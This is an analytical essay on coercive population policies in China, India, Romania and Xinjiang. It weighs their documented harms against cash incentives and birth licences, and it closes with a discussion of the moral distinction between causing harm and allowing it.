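The $100 billion enforcement cost in that example was invented, because nobody has worked out a real figure. Researchers have measured some of the harm from coercive policies fairly well, including the shortage of girls in China and the deaths that followed Romania's abortion ban. But nobody recorded how many Chinese women had an abortion only because officials left them no choice.

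### Operations in China

Chinese officials used force well before the one-child rule. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes how birth-planning workers in the 1970s kept records of each woman's births, contraception and menstrual cycle to find unauthorised pregnancies early. Some factories had quotas for babies as well as for goods. Birth-planning workers pressed women who became pregnant without permission to have abortions, and pressed their husbands and relatives too. They also threatened to deny the baby the household registration needed for ration coupons and schooling. In 1979–80 the anthropologist Steven Mosher reported that officials in rural Guangdong had confined dozens of pregnant women for days or weeks and harangued them to agree to abortions.

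The health ministry's counts rose sharply with each campaign.

| Operations (millions) | 1971 | 1978 | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisations of women | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| Abortions | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 14.4 |

Doctors performed about 14 million more sterilisations of women and 9 million more abortions in 1983 than in 1978. The increase gives a rough idea of what the campaign added, but the figures don't show how many of the women consented. Some wanted these operations, and officials were already using force in 1978.

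Women had little legal protection. According to *Recent trend and correlates of induced abortion in China*, many provincial rules prescribed abortion for pregnancies over the birth limit. *Illegal births and legal abortions* reports that before 2001 most of the rules were decisions and letters from the Communist Party or civil administration, not laws. In 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion at seven months because her family had not paid a fine of about 40,000 yuan.

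### The one-vote veto

The "one-vote veto" denied promotion to officials who missed their birth targets. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that it caused close to half of the fall in China's fertility during the 1990s.

The veto worked because it made a birth far more costly to the official than to society. Suppose a township has reached its quota of 200 births and another woman is pregnant. The birth would cost other people $1,000, the woman values having the child at $50,000, and the official would lose a promotion worth $20,000 to him. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the birth should go ahead. But the official loses $20,000 if she gives birth and nothing if he forces her to have an abortion.

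Some families evaded the rules by reporting children born at different times as twins. Some couples of mixed ethnicity registered their children as members of a minority, because minorities were allowed more children. Other families hid their children. In 2015 the government estimated that about 13 million people had no household registration, many because their parents had broken the limits.

### Missing girls

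About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Many Chinese parents wanted at least one son, especially in the countryside, where a daughter usually joined her husband's family and a son supported his parents in old age. The chance of having no son after n births is about

0.49ⁿ

The chance of having no son is 49% after one birth, 24% after two and 6% after four. A couple who could have four children would very probably have a son by chance, but nearly half of couples limited to one child would have no son. Some parents aborted female fetuses after ultrasound scans became available, and some abandoned, neglected or killed baby girls.

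Using the synthetic control method, Wang attributes 10.69 million missing girls and 21 million of China's 40 million surplus men to the one-child rule. By his estimate, the rule added 5 boys per 100 girls among children born between 1991 and 2000, and 9 among those born between 2001 and 2005. Like his estimate of averted births, these figures depend on which countries he used for comparison. Some of the girls counted as missing were alive, but their parents had hidden them from the census. The rule also can't explain the whole surplus of boys, since South Korea had about 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990 without any birth limit.

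Whether an aborted girl counts as a loss depends on the disputed questions about potential people, but a girl who died of neglect after birth is a loss on any view. The surplus of men also harms those who cannot find wives. Guo and colleagues describe families with sons saving more and buying housing to compete for brides, and some men turning to crime for the money to marry.

### What couples lost

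Couples who gave up a child they wanted suffered a loss even if no official ever visited them. Huang, Pan and Zhou (2025), in *One-Child Policy, Marriage Distortion, and Welfare Loss*, study this loss through changes in people's behaviour. They use the fact that quotas differed between ethnic groups, and fines differed between provinces and over time. In response to tighter limits, more people stayed unmarried, and more Han Chinese married members of minorities.

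The working-paper version of the study put the loss at about 4.9% of yearly household income. Distorted marriage choices accounted for about a sixth of this, and the restriction on births for the rest. For a household earning 20,000 yuan a year, the loss is equivalent to an extra tax of about 980 yuan every year.

If the one-child rule prevented 50 million births, as Wang estimates, China's population in 2015 was about 3.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been. By Canning's rule of thumb, that would raise income per head by at most about 3.5%, which is less than the estimated loss to the people coerced. If the rule prevented 400 million births, the gain could be much larger. But an estimate of the loss based on people's choices probably misses much of the harm to a woman whom officials took to a clinic by force, because she had no choice.

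### Old age

In China, children have long been most parents' main support in old age. Guo and colleagues report that people affected by the birth limits of the 1970s are more likely to die earlier, to be depressed and to have poorer memory and reasoning. Their children also visit them less often. Public insurance for long-term care offset only part of this. Parents who had fewer children saved more and spent more on each child's education, but the extra support from better-educated children did not make up for having fewer of them. Chinese researchers have estimated that about a million families lost their only child.

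Cost-benefit analysis can easily understate these losses. They come decades after the births, so discounting makes them look small, while the food and clothing saved on a child who is never born count almost in full.

### What women and children gained

The limits also had benefits. Under the rules of the 1970s, women married later and more of them worked. Guo and colleagues cite studies finding that women under strict limits had more schooling and were more likely to become managers. Parents with fewer children spent more on each child, which improved the children's education and health.

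When the government let all couples have a second child in 2016, employers discriminated more against women who might now have one, and women's working hours and pay fell. So the earlier limit had probably protected some women's careers. A woman who wanted only one child may also have been glad of a rule she could cite if her husband's parents wanted more grandchildren.

One study found that birth limits reduced domestic violence in the countryside but increased it in cities, where some men reacted badly to their wives' new independence. Parents invested more in each child, but the limits lowered the population's average education because they were strictest for educated city families.

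Defenders of the limits can count only the part of these benefits that voluntary measures would not have produced. Girls' schooling and free contraception also help women to work and parents to spend more on each child, without requiring anyone to have an abortion.

### India's Emergency

In 1951 India announced the world's first national programme to limit population growth. From the mid-1960s the central government gave each state yearly targets for sterilisations and IUDs, and paid people who accepted them. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made family planning one of his main causes and pressed the states' chief ministers for results.

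Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, explain that the programme stayed almost the same on paper, although from April 1976 the central government allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory by law. In practice, the pressure on public employees changed. Depending on the state, health workers, teachers, tax collectors or police officers had sterilisation targets, often weekly, and could lose their pay or jobs for missing them. Many also had to be sterilised themselves to keep their jobs or benefits.

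| Year | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2.49 million | 2.62 million |
| 1976–77 | 4.26 million | 8.13 million |

The targets come from NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh*, and the total for 1976–77 from the government's Press Information Bureau. Doctors performed 1.7 million of these operations in September 1976 alone. Pelras and Renk measure the intensity of coercion in each state as

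(sterilisations − target) / target

In 1976–77, India performed about 90% more sterilizations than the central government had asked for. Haryana, next to Delhi, performed 4.29 times its target, while Kerala fell slightly short of its own.

After the Emergency, a commission under Justice J. C. Shah received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 sterilisations of unmarried people, according to a government answer to the Lok Sabha (2025), the lower house of parliament. Pelras and Renk give 1,690 deaths. They also count 9,566 complaints of compulsion and more than 110,000 reports of operations on people who were ineligible because they were unmarried, over 55 or had fewer than two children. Sterilising a man of 60 prevents few births, if any, but it counted towards a target as much as sterilising a man of 30. The true numbers are probably higher, since the drives fell hardest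 on people with the least power to complain, whom Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* lists as the poor, lower castes, Muslims and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples.

In January 1977 Gandhi called an election and stopped the campaign. Her party lost in March, and voters were more likely to reject it in the states with the most coercion. Indian voters ended the policy within two years, while Chinese couples, who had no such vote, lived under birth limits for half a century.

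### Vaccines and trust

The campaign also made parents wary of other health services. Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey of rural families to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings. In a state that reached twice its target, the younger children were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine, and 34% less likely to have had the one against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, than if the state had only met it.

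Comparing siblings is a good method because it removes differences between families, but it does not remove the effects of everything else that changed in a state at the same time. The study covers only 16 states. The result for any vaccine is still statistically significant after a correction for this small number, but the 34% result is much less certain. Pelras and Renk also looked for other explanations, such as states spending less on health, and thought lost trust fitted the evidence better.

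Two papers by the economist Pramod Sur link the campaign to how people use health care today. *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021) finds lower vaccination rates where coercion was more intense. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) uses the same history to explain why most Indian households pay private practitioners, most of whom have no medical qualifications, even though qualified doctors in public hospitals treat people for free. These long-run links are weaker evidence than the comparison of siblings, because mothers in the high-coercion states already had less schooling and lived in villages somewhat further from health services. Both differences could lower vaccination rates without any sterilisation drive.

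Before the Emergency, men had about three-quarters of India's sterilisations. Afterwards men turned against the operation, and now nearly all those who have it are women, for whom it is riskier. In 2014, fifteen women died after operations at a sterilisation camp in Chhattisgarh state.

### India's two-child rules

India kept its national targets until 1996. From the 1990s several states barred people with more than two children from standing for local office, and some states also barred them from government jobs. In 2020 Madhya Pradesh ordered health workers to meet sterilisation targets or risk losing pay, but withdrew the order after critics compared it with the Emergency.

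Official opinion in India has changed quickly this year. In September the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council published a working paper that called for an end to sterilisation payments and population-control rules. Business Standard's *With TFR at 1.9, EAC-PM calls for end to sterilisation incentives* (2026) reports that India's total fertility rate was 1.9 in 2024, and 1.6 without Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. But about 80% of the national budget for family-planning payments still went to sterilisation. Gujarat's fertility has been below replacement for a decade, yet its 2026–27 budget set aside 120 million rupees to pay community health workers 1,000 rupees for each of 120,000 people they persuade to accept permanent contraception.

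The New Indian Express' *India's fertility rate has fallen below replacement level* (2026) quotes Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the council, who supports family planning for health and personal choice but not to control population. The paper warns India not to repeat China's mistake of keeping its limits for years after their harm was clear. In November the Supreme Court asked for a fresh look at the two-child rules. The judges thought the rules could hurt women most and keep them out of politics, according to Hindustan Times' *Policies need to be in tune with reality* (2026). Many women have little say over how many children they have, so a rule that punishes both parents equally can punish a wife for her husband's decision. After Madhya Pradesh changed its policy, only a handful of states still had such rules, according to Hindustan Times' *India's changing population trends demand a new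 demographic policy* (2026).

Low fertility is a weak reason to give up these measures, because they could return if births rose. *Scrapping The Two-Child Norm Will Be Counterproductive For India* (Kang, 2026) already defends the rules for states where fertility is still high. The court's concern about women, by contrast, doesn't depend on the birth rate.

### Romania's abortion ban

Romania used coercion to raise its birth rate. In the mid-1960s abortion was legal and cheap there, modern contraceptives were scarce, and women had about four abortions for every live birth. In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned abortion for most women. The exceptions included women over 45, women who already had four children, and pregnancies that resulted from rape or endangered the mother's life.

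The number of births almost doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the total fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7. The rate then fell as women found illegal abortions, and by 1983 it was back to about 2. The government responded with stricter enforcement, including compulsory gynaecological examinations at workplaces.

Romania's maternal death rate roughly doubled, from about 85 per 100,000 live births before the abortion ban to about 170 in 1989, the highest in Europe. Unsafe abortions caused more than four-fifths of the 1989 deaths and killed roughly 10,000 women while the ban was in force. The new government legalised abortion within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and the maternal death rate halved the following year. Such a quick drop is strong evidence that the ban had caused most of the deaths.

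The effect on the children is harder to measure. The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches (2006) found that children born just after the ban did better at school and work, on average, than those born just before it. This was because educated city women had used abortion most, so the ban raised births most among them. When he compared children from similar backgrounds, those born after the ban did worse. Many parents also left children they could not support in state institutions, which held more than 100,000 children by the end of the regime.

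Researchers later showed how badly these institutions harmed children. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, they randomly assigned 136 young children to foster care or to stay in institutions. At four and a half, the average IQ was 73 for those who stayed, 81 for those in foster care and 109 for children who had always lived with their families.

A supporter of the total view could reply that the ban created several hundred thousand people, most of whom are probably glad to be alive, and that the benefit of their lives may outweigh the harm of the women's deaths. Anyone who rejects this conclusion needs a reason other than total welfare, such as a woman's right to refuse a pregnancy.

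### Xinjiang

China tightened its birth limits in Xinjiang while relaxing them elsewhere. The Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who live mostly in this north-western region, could for decades have more children than the Han. In 2017 the regional government set the same limits for both groups and began to punish violations much more strictly. The birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019. In a 2022 assessment, the UN human rights office reported 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in Xinjiang in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole. It found credible indications that officials had violated reproductive rights through coercion.

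Rahman (2025), in *'Treated Like an Animal'*, cites local government plans for 2019 to sterilise 14,872 women in the Hotan City area and 8,064 in Pishan County. The plans don't show how many operations took place. Zumrat Dawut, a mother of three, told Rahman that officials sterilised her in 2018, some months after her release from an internment camp, and that her neighbourhood had an order to sterilise 200 women. Her husband offered to have the operation instead, but officials refused because he was a foreigner. American doctors later told her that her sterilisation could not be reversed.

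*Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* quotes a 2020 directive from a county in northern Xinjiang to class married women who used long-term birth control as "trustworthy personnel". Officials could send people they considered untrustworthy to an internment camp, so a woman who signed a consent form under this rule had not consented freely.

The Chinese government denies forced sterilisation and calls the accounts, including Dawut's, lies. Nobody outside the government knows how many women it has sterilised or to what extent the practice continues. But the plans and the figures showing the fall in births come from official Chinese sources, and they fit what the women say.

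By 2017 the government wanted more births nationwide, so the usual case for birth limits can't explain this policy. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, measures intended to prevent births within an ethnic or religious group are genocide if the aim is to destroy the group, in whole or in part. The US State Department applied the term in 2021, but the UN assessment did not.

### Which costs could an analyst have predicted?

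An analyst could have predicted many of these costs. In its open letter of September 1980, the Chinese Communist Party mentioned fears that the one-child rule would produce an ageing population, too few workers, more men than women, and couples with too many old people to support. It answered that ageing would not be a problem before the end of the century and that a different policy could follow in thirty years. In Romania, anyone who knew that abortion was common and contraceptives were scarce could have expected women to turn to illegal abortions. The loss to parents was also foreseeable, though Enke and others left it out.

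Deaths from surgery are predictable too. The Shah Commission's 1,774 reported deaths amount to about 165 per million sterilisations. At that rate, India would have had about 1,100 deaths if the states had met their targets without exceeding them. The operations beyond the targets account for the other 660 or so.

Those extra operations, and the many thousands performed on ineligible people, resulted from how the government ran the programme. Officials lost pay or promotion if they performed too few operations, but faced no penalty for performing too many. The government counted operations without checking whether people had agreed to them. Officials pressed hardest on poor people, who could not easily refuse, and the officials who could have reported the abuse were often responsible for it.

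Defenders of birth limits can say that these were faults in enforcement, which a better government would avoid. Singapore's example partly supports them, since it penalised large families without forcing anyone to have an operation. But India's programme had been voluntary in principle for two decades before officials turned it into mass coercion, with hardly any change to its written rules. China's central government sometimes condemned local abuses but kept the promotion rule that encouraged them.

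A careful analyst should therefore count abuse as a likely cost. Suppose a programme would bring $10 million in benefits and do $8 million of harm if officials followed the rules, but there is a 40% chance that they would abuse their power and triple the harm. The expected harm is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 24, or $14.4 million, so the programme fails a cost-benefit test that it would pass if the analyst ignored abuse.

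The loss of trust in vaccines was harder to predict, and an analyst in 1975 could hardly have quantified it. But the same health service was sterilising parents and vaccinating their children, so the analyst could at least have expected some parents to avoid both.

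## If births impose costs, why force people rather than pay them?

A government could pay couples to have fewer children instead of forcing them to. The best-known argument for coercion is Hardin's, that parents behave like herdsmen overgrazing a shared pasture. Hardin thought this happened wherever a welfare state helps to feed and school their children. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who listened would have fewer children than people who didn't, and responsible people would slowly disappear. This argument assumes that children inherit their parents' views on family size. The steep fall in births since 1968 in many countries that forced nobody counts against it.

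Hardin illustrated his remedy, mutual coercion, with bank robbery, which society forbids, and parking, which a city only charges for. He wrote of offering drivers "carefully biased options" instead of a ban. Banning robbery makes sense because the robber's gain is simply the bank's loss. Parking gives the driver something of real value, and a meter leaves the space to whoever needs it most. Having a child is much more like parking in this respect, but Hardin still concluded that people must give up the freedom to breed, and he never described the law he wanted. Indian voters had a chance to agree to coercion in 1977, and they voted the government out.

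### Putting a price on a birth

Economists usually deal with an external cost by charging for it. If a birth costs other people $1,000, a tax of $1,000 makes the parents count that cost, and couples who value having the child at more than $1,000 can pay the tax and have it. Offering $1,000 to couples who forgo a birth gives them the same incentive, because a couple who have the child give up $1,000 either way.

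The US National Academies' *Can a couple's fertility behavior impose costs on society at large?*, published in 1986, compares a fixed limit on family size with taxes or payments that encourage smaller families. A limit does the most harm to the people who most want another child, whereas under a tax or payment, the couples who decide against another child are likely to be the ones who mind least.

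The National Academies also warn against counting every loss as an external cost. A farmer who plants an extra acre of wheat lowers the price for other farmers, but buyers gain what the farmers lose. Similarly, extra births lower wages and raise the return to land, but much of this effect is a shift of income from workers to landowners. That shift may still worry a government that cares about poverty. Births do impose external costs when they add to the overuse of forests or to what taxpayers spend on schools. Where taxpayers fund pensions, a birth can also benefit other people.

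Economists disagree about whether an extra birth is, overall, a cost or a benefit to other people. Bohn and Stuart's *Calculation of a Population Externality* (2015) assumes that governments restrict greenhouse gases, so each extra person leaves a smaller share of the permitted emissions for everyone else. An earlier version, *Global Warming and the Population Externality*, put the right tax at 5% of a parent's lifetime income per child when the restriction begins and 21% in the long run. But in Cato Unbound's *Population, Fertility, and Liberty* (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated that an American child pays about $83,000 more in taxes than it costs the government, which would justify paying parents. He had first published a figure of $217,000, then realised that it covered all of an average parent's children.

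Econlib's *Economic Justification for Chinese Coercion* goes too far in concluding that the idea of external costs is useless or dangerous because it can be used to defend almost any limit on births. Some external costs are real, as when a growing village exhausts its well. But when nobody is sure what price to put on a birth, it matters how much harm the wrong price would do.

### Licences to have children

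Pollution regulators often cap total emissions and let firms trade permits within the cap. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a similar system for births, which De la Croix and Gosseries (2006) quote in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*. Each girl nearing adulthood would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number keeps the population steady, divided into tenths. Ten tenths would allow one legal birth, and women could buy, sell, inherit or give away tenths.

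Suppose a tenth costs $50. A woman who wants three children needs 30 tenths and has 22, so she pays $400 for the other eight. A woman who wants one child sells twelve and receives $600.

Boulding expected the rich to buy licences from the poor, which would make incomes more equal. De la Croix and Gosseries find that this depends on the price of a licence. In their model, poorer couples start with larger families, so if licences are cheap they buy them from richer couples, who have fewer children, and money flows to the rich. Poorer couples benefit only if licences are expensive enough that they sell them instead. David Heer later suggested giving a woman whose child died before 18 enough licence units to have another, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes defended a simpler version with one birthright per person, so that a couple could have two children without buying anything.

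The difficult case is a woman who is pregnant with a third child and has no licence. If she is poor, she can't pay a fine, and forcing her to have an abortion would make the scheme as coercive as China's. Heer thought the government could instead buy one licence for each unlicensed baby, which would keep total births fixed. But if the state punished nobody, few people would buy a licence. No government has tried the plan.

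### What a refusal shows

Enke calculated that preventing a birth in a poor country was worth $263 to other people. Suppose a government offers that much to each of three couples planning a child. The first column gives the least money each couple would accept not to have the child.

| Child is worth, to the couple | Do they take $263? | Net gain from preventing the birth |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Yes | $223 |
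| $150 | Yes | $113 |
| $500 | No | −$237 |

Paying couples prevents two births and brings a net gain of $336. Forcing all three couples prevents a third birth but reduces the net gain to $99. An analyst who looked only at the forced programme's total would approve it, even though using force lowers the net gain by $237.

The conclusion doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If other people gain $263 when a birth is prevented, a couple who refuse $263 value the child at more than others would gain, so preventing the birth does more harm than good. Couples who would take the money don't need to be forced. The state therefore needs force only for couples whose births should go ahead by the method's own test, even before counting any harm from the force itself. Livingstone made a similar point in 1975, arguing that the benefit of preventing a birth counts only after subtracting enough money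 to compensate the parents fully, which "could be very large indeed".

Payments are also safer than force if the estimate is wrong. Most of Enke's $263 is money the parents would have spent themselves. If the true external cost is only $50, preventing the second couple's birth is a mistake too, and paying $263 leaves society $90 worse off, while force leaves it $540 worse off. A mistaken payment can never cost society more than $263 per couple, because couples who value a child at more than that will refuse it, whereas the loss from force has no such limit.

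### Thirty dollars a year

Enke proposed paying people. In *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth* he suggested that a country with a yearly income of $100 a head could pay women $30, about four months of one person's consumption, for each year without a pregnancy. A woman would register at a clinic and collect $10 every 17 weeks if an examination found that she wasn't pregnant. She could use any method to avoid pregnancy. Men would receive between $148 and $260 for a vasectomy, depending on their wives' ages. Enke compared this to offering an American nearly $10,000.

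Some of this money would go to people who wanted no more children anyway. Enke assumed a 1 in 4 chance of a birth each year, so the government pays four women, or $120, for each birth it postpones. If half the women who sign up would have avoided pregnancy without the money, each postponed birth costs $240. If three-quarters would have, it costs $480, nearly twice what Enke thought a prevented birth was worth.

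Quebec, which paid parents to have more children, offers evidence of this problem. Caplan cites a study in which a bonus of 1,000 Canadian dollars made couples 16.9% more likely to have a child, and concludes that the government paid four bonuses for each extra birth. His figures imply about seven. At Quebec's fertility rate of 1.5, four women would have had six children without the bonus and seven with it, and all seven births would have qualified for the bonus.

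Enke argued that a bonus uses up no resources because it only moves money from taxpayers to couples. That is true of the country as a whole, but the government still has to raise the money. He estimated that about 8 women in every 100 people would be eligible at any time. Paying each of them $30 comes to $2.40 a year per head of population, 24 times the cost of the contraception. A government that can't afford this may find force attractive, but force leaves the couples to bear the burden without compensation.

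### Rich couples, poor couples and disasters

A labourer might take $263 to feed the children he already has, while a landowner with no stronger wish for another child would turn it down. So a poor couple's acceptance doesn't prove that they care little about having the child. But if they refuse more than two years' income, they must want the child very badly. The argument against force is therefore strongest for poor couples, and states have mostly used force on them.

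This argument is weaker for the rich, since the landowner may refuse only because he has plenty of money. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the people who bear the cost of his children, an analyst could fairly count that $263 cost as $2,630. That is a good reason to charge him more, but no reason to sterilise him.

A tax on births doesn't show what couples want the way a payment does. If a couple can't pay $263, that shows only that they are poor, and for them the tax works much like a ban. The test works only if couples hold the right to have a child, so that the state has to buy it from them.

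Fairness is one argument for compulsory limits. The National Academies compare the choice between payments and limits to the choice between a volunteer army and a draft. Payments attract mostly the poor, while a limit that applies to everyone shares the burden. In practice, limits have not fallen equally on everyone. In 2014 the Chinese film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan for having three children, a fine that few other families could have paid.

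The price could also be badly wrong because it leaves out disasters. Enke's $263 includes nothing for famine or a ruined climate, and the people who would suffer most may not be born yet, so they can't offer money to prevent these disasters. The payment could be raised to cover the expected damage, but some damage comes suddenly. A fishery may recover every year until catches pass a certain point and then collapse, so a price on catches set slightly too low would destroy it. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when damage rises this steeply, fixing the quantity is safer than fixing the price.

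That is the best economic reason for preferring a limit to a payment, but it doesn't fit births well. One year's births change the population only slightly, so a government has decades to notice that its payment is too low and raise it. If a disaster were too close for that, forced birth control would also be too slow to prevent it.

### When an offer becomes pressure

Philosophers often distinguish offers from threats by what happens to a person who refuses. An offer leaves her where she was, and a threat leaves her worse off. By this standard, Enke's $30 is an offer. Suppose instead that the government gives every woman $30 worth of food and takes it away from those who become pregnant. The sum is the same, but a woman who becomes pregnant loses something she had.

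The test depends on the starting point, which people can dispute. Hickey and colleagues use the bioethicist Robert Veatch's definition, under which an incentive is positive if it makes people better off than they believe they are entitled to be. They admit that such beliefs can be unreasonable, so calling an incentive positive doesn't establish whether it is coercive. It is more useful to ask what the state already owes people. A government that owes its hungry citizens famine relief is threatening them if it offers that relief only in return for sterilisation.

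An offer can also turn into pressure after someone accepts it. If a woman relies on the $30 and her contraception fails, continuing the pregnancy costs her about a third of her yearly consumption, so money meant to prevent conception becomes a reason to have an abortion. Yearly payments at least let her change her mind, whereas a man who takes $260 for a vasectomy after a bad harvest may regret it when harvests improve.

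Enke also wanted generous fees for doctors and for midwives who brought in new participants. This was the most dangerous part of his plan, because it made their income depend on a woman's consent. Hickey and colleagues think payments to officials and go-betweens are more likely to lead to coercion than payments to the couple, and India's sterilisation drives support that view.

Some critics object to large offers even when there is no penalty for refusing, because the money may overwhelm a person's judgement. Many people oppose paying living kidney donors for this reason. Hickey and colleagues reply that such offers are most worrying when people act against their own interests, and that research finds parents no happier, on average, than people without children. But an average for all parents is very weak evidence about a couple who wanted a third child and accepted money not to have one.

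Livingstone also argued that paying small families is the reverse of a child allowance, so children in large families lose out because of a decision they had no part in. Hickey and colleagues suggest paying people to use contraception or attend a clinic, however many children they have, which would reduce this harm.

### Carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich

Hickey and colleagues accept every kind of measure on their coercion spectrum, from schooling to penalties, except force. They reject force because it violates people's autonomy and usually their bodies, does serious harm, and has fallen mainly on vulnerable groups. These reasons would still apply even if the external cost of a birth were enormous.

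They think governments should go beyond schooling and health care, partly because these have the least effect in rich countries, where emissions per head are highest. As a means of persuasion, they point to television dramas in which characters change their minds about family size, such as India's *Hum Log*, which drew 60 to 90% of the viewing audience. Their slogan for incentives is "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich". Poor women might receive money for filling contraceptive prescriptions, while richer parents would lose tax credits or pay a tax on each additional child, at a rate that rises with income. Some rich couples would have the child and pay the tax, and the state could spend the money on cutting emissions. The authors wanted American fertility to fall from 1.9 births per woman to about 1.4. It had fallen to about 1.6 by 2024 without any such tax.

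R Street Institute's *No, a child tax is not like a carbon tax* (2016) points out that a couple without a child spend the money they save on something else, perhaps a flight to Tahiti. It also argues that a carbon tax encourages companies to develop cleaner technology, while a child tax does nothing to change what cars run on. This is a strong objection to replacing a carbon tax with a child tax, but a weaker one to using both, because on Bohn and Stuart's reasoning an extra person still imposes a cost when governments already restrict emissions.

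BioEdge's *Let's fight climate change with population engineering* disputes the claim that most people live in cultures that push them to have children. Hickey and colleagues rely on this claim when they say that persuasion and payments only offset existing pressure to have children. The claim is harder to believe now than in 2016 because birth rates are falling nearly everywhere, though a culture can praise large families while people have small ones.

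The payments to the poor have the worst history of any part of the plan. Nursing Clio compares the plan with 1990s proposals to limit births among women who used crack, though it accepts that the two differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists suggest fertility control as a way to combat climate change* (2019), an opinion article, describes an "unresolvable" tension between treating family planning as climate policy and respecting a person's right to have a child. The two aims are compatible while a woman wants contraception but conflict when she wants another baby. A clinic whose funding depends on births prevented then has a reason to pressure her, even if it has no power to force her.

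## Is a state that allows a harm as responsible as one that causes it?

A government that pays couples to have fewer children has to accept refusals, so some births it hoped to prevent will happen anyway. Advocates of force have said that such a government is as much to blame for any hunger that follows as if it had taken the food away itself. Whether they are right depends on an old dispute in moral philosophy about the difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent it, known as the distinction between doing and allowing.

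### Why expected value ignores the difference

Suppose a government could sterilise a million people by force, and its forecasters expect this to prevent 200 deaths from hunger among other people. At the death rate reported from India's Emergency, the sterilisations would kill about 165 people. Counting only deaths, the policy would save a net total of about 35 lives.

Expected value depends only on outcomes and their probabilities, so a death on the operating table counts the same as a death from hunger, even though the state's surgeons would cause the first and the state would only fail to prevent the second.

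An analyst could add the difference by counting each death that the state causes as k deaths. The drive then passes only if

200 > 165 × k

which is true only when k is below about 1.2. Anyone who thinks that killing a person is even a quarter worse than letting one die must therefore reject the drive. Economists can't work out k from wages or safety surveys, because whether k is greater than 1 is a moral question.

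### Two drownings

The American philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, so that k should be 1. He described two men who would each gain an inheritance if a young cousin died. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him drown. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith, and Rachels thought the two cases differed only in that Smith killed and Jones let die.

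The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Scott Hill denies that the cases match, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith did not have the option of letting him die. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, points out that a factor can matter in many cases without making a difference in every pair of cases.

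Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful one for public policy. He thought the distinction between causing and allowing harm was about how much justification each requires, and that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die could be equally bad. The police may enter your home for reasons that would not excuse a neighbour, but a police raid with no justification is at least as bad as a neighbour's break-in. Smith and Jones had no justification, so we can learn little from their cases about a state that claims to have a good one.

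### Whose body is it?

The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a judge who can frame and execute an innocent man to stop a riot that will kill five people. Most people think he must not do it, but they also think the driver of a runaway tram may steer away from five people on the track and hit one. Foot's explanation was that the driver kills someone whatever he does, whereas the judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die. She thought people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to help.

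Judith Jarvis Thomson found a case that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't explain. If a bystander at a switch can divert the tram, she too must choose between killing one person and letting five die, and most people think she may divert it. But the distinction still seems to matter here. As Frances Kamm observes, if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone, whereas she could do either if killing and letting die were morally equal.

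Quinn tried to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. If other people may injure or kill you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, your wishes never settle what happens to your body. Your body would then seem, he wrote, "to belong to the human community". Forced sterilisation is close to a literal example, because if a state may sterilise a woman whenever the benefits outweigh the harms, her refusal counts only as one of those harms.

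Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn had shown only that some rights must take priority, not that they must be rights against interference. She joked that we could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

### Drawing the line

Kagan and Jonathan Bennett attacked the distinction between causing and allowing harm differently, by asking what it consists of. One test says that a person causes a harm if it would not have happened had that person never existed. Kagan imagined a king whose younger brother squanders his inheritance and starves after the king refuses to feed him. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By this test the king killed his brother, though he plainly only let him die.

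Another test is whether the harm would have happened if the person had stayed at home that day. Howard-Snyder describes a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would otherwise have done the same. The test wrongly implies that the officer merely allowed the death. A local official in India or China could have made the equally bad excuse that someone else would have filled his sterilisation quota if he had refused.

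Bennett proposed that a person does a harm if most of the things he could have done would have avoided it, and allows it if most of them would not. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because nearly anything else he could have done would have spared it, while someone who doesn't move a slug out of the way of a car lets it die. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral importance of its own, since it is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter. He suggested that killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid.

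But Bennett's test also gives wrong answers. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots a man while a second assassin stands ready to shoot him if the first hesitates. The man would have died almost whatever the first assassin did, so on Bennett's account the first assassin only allowed the death.

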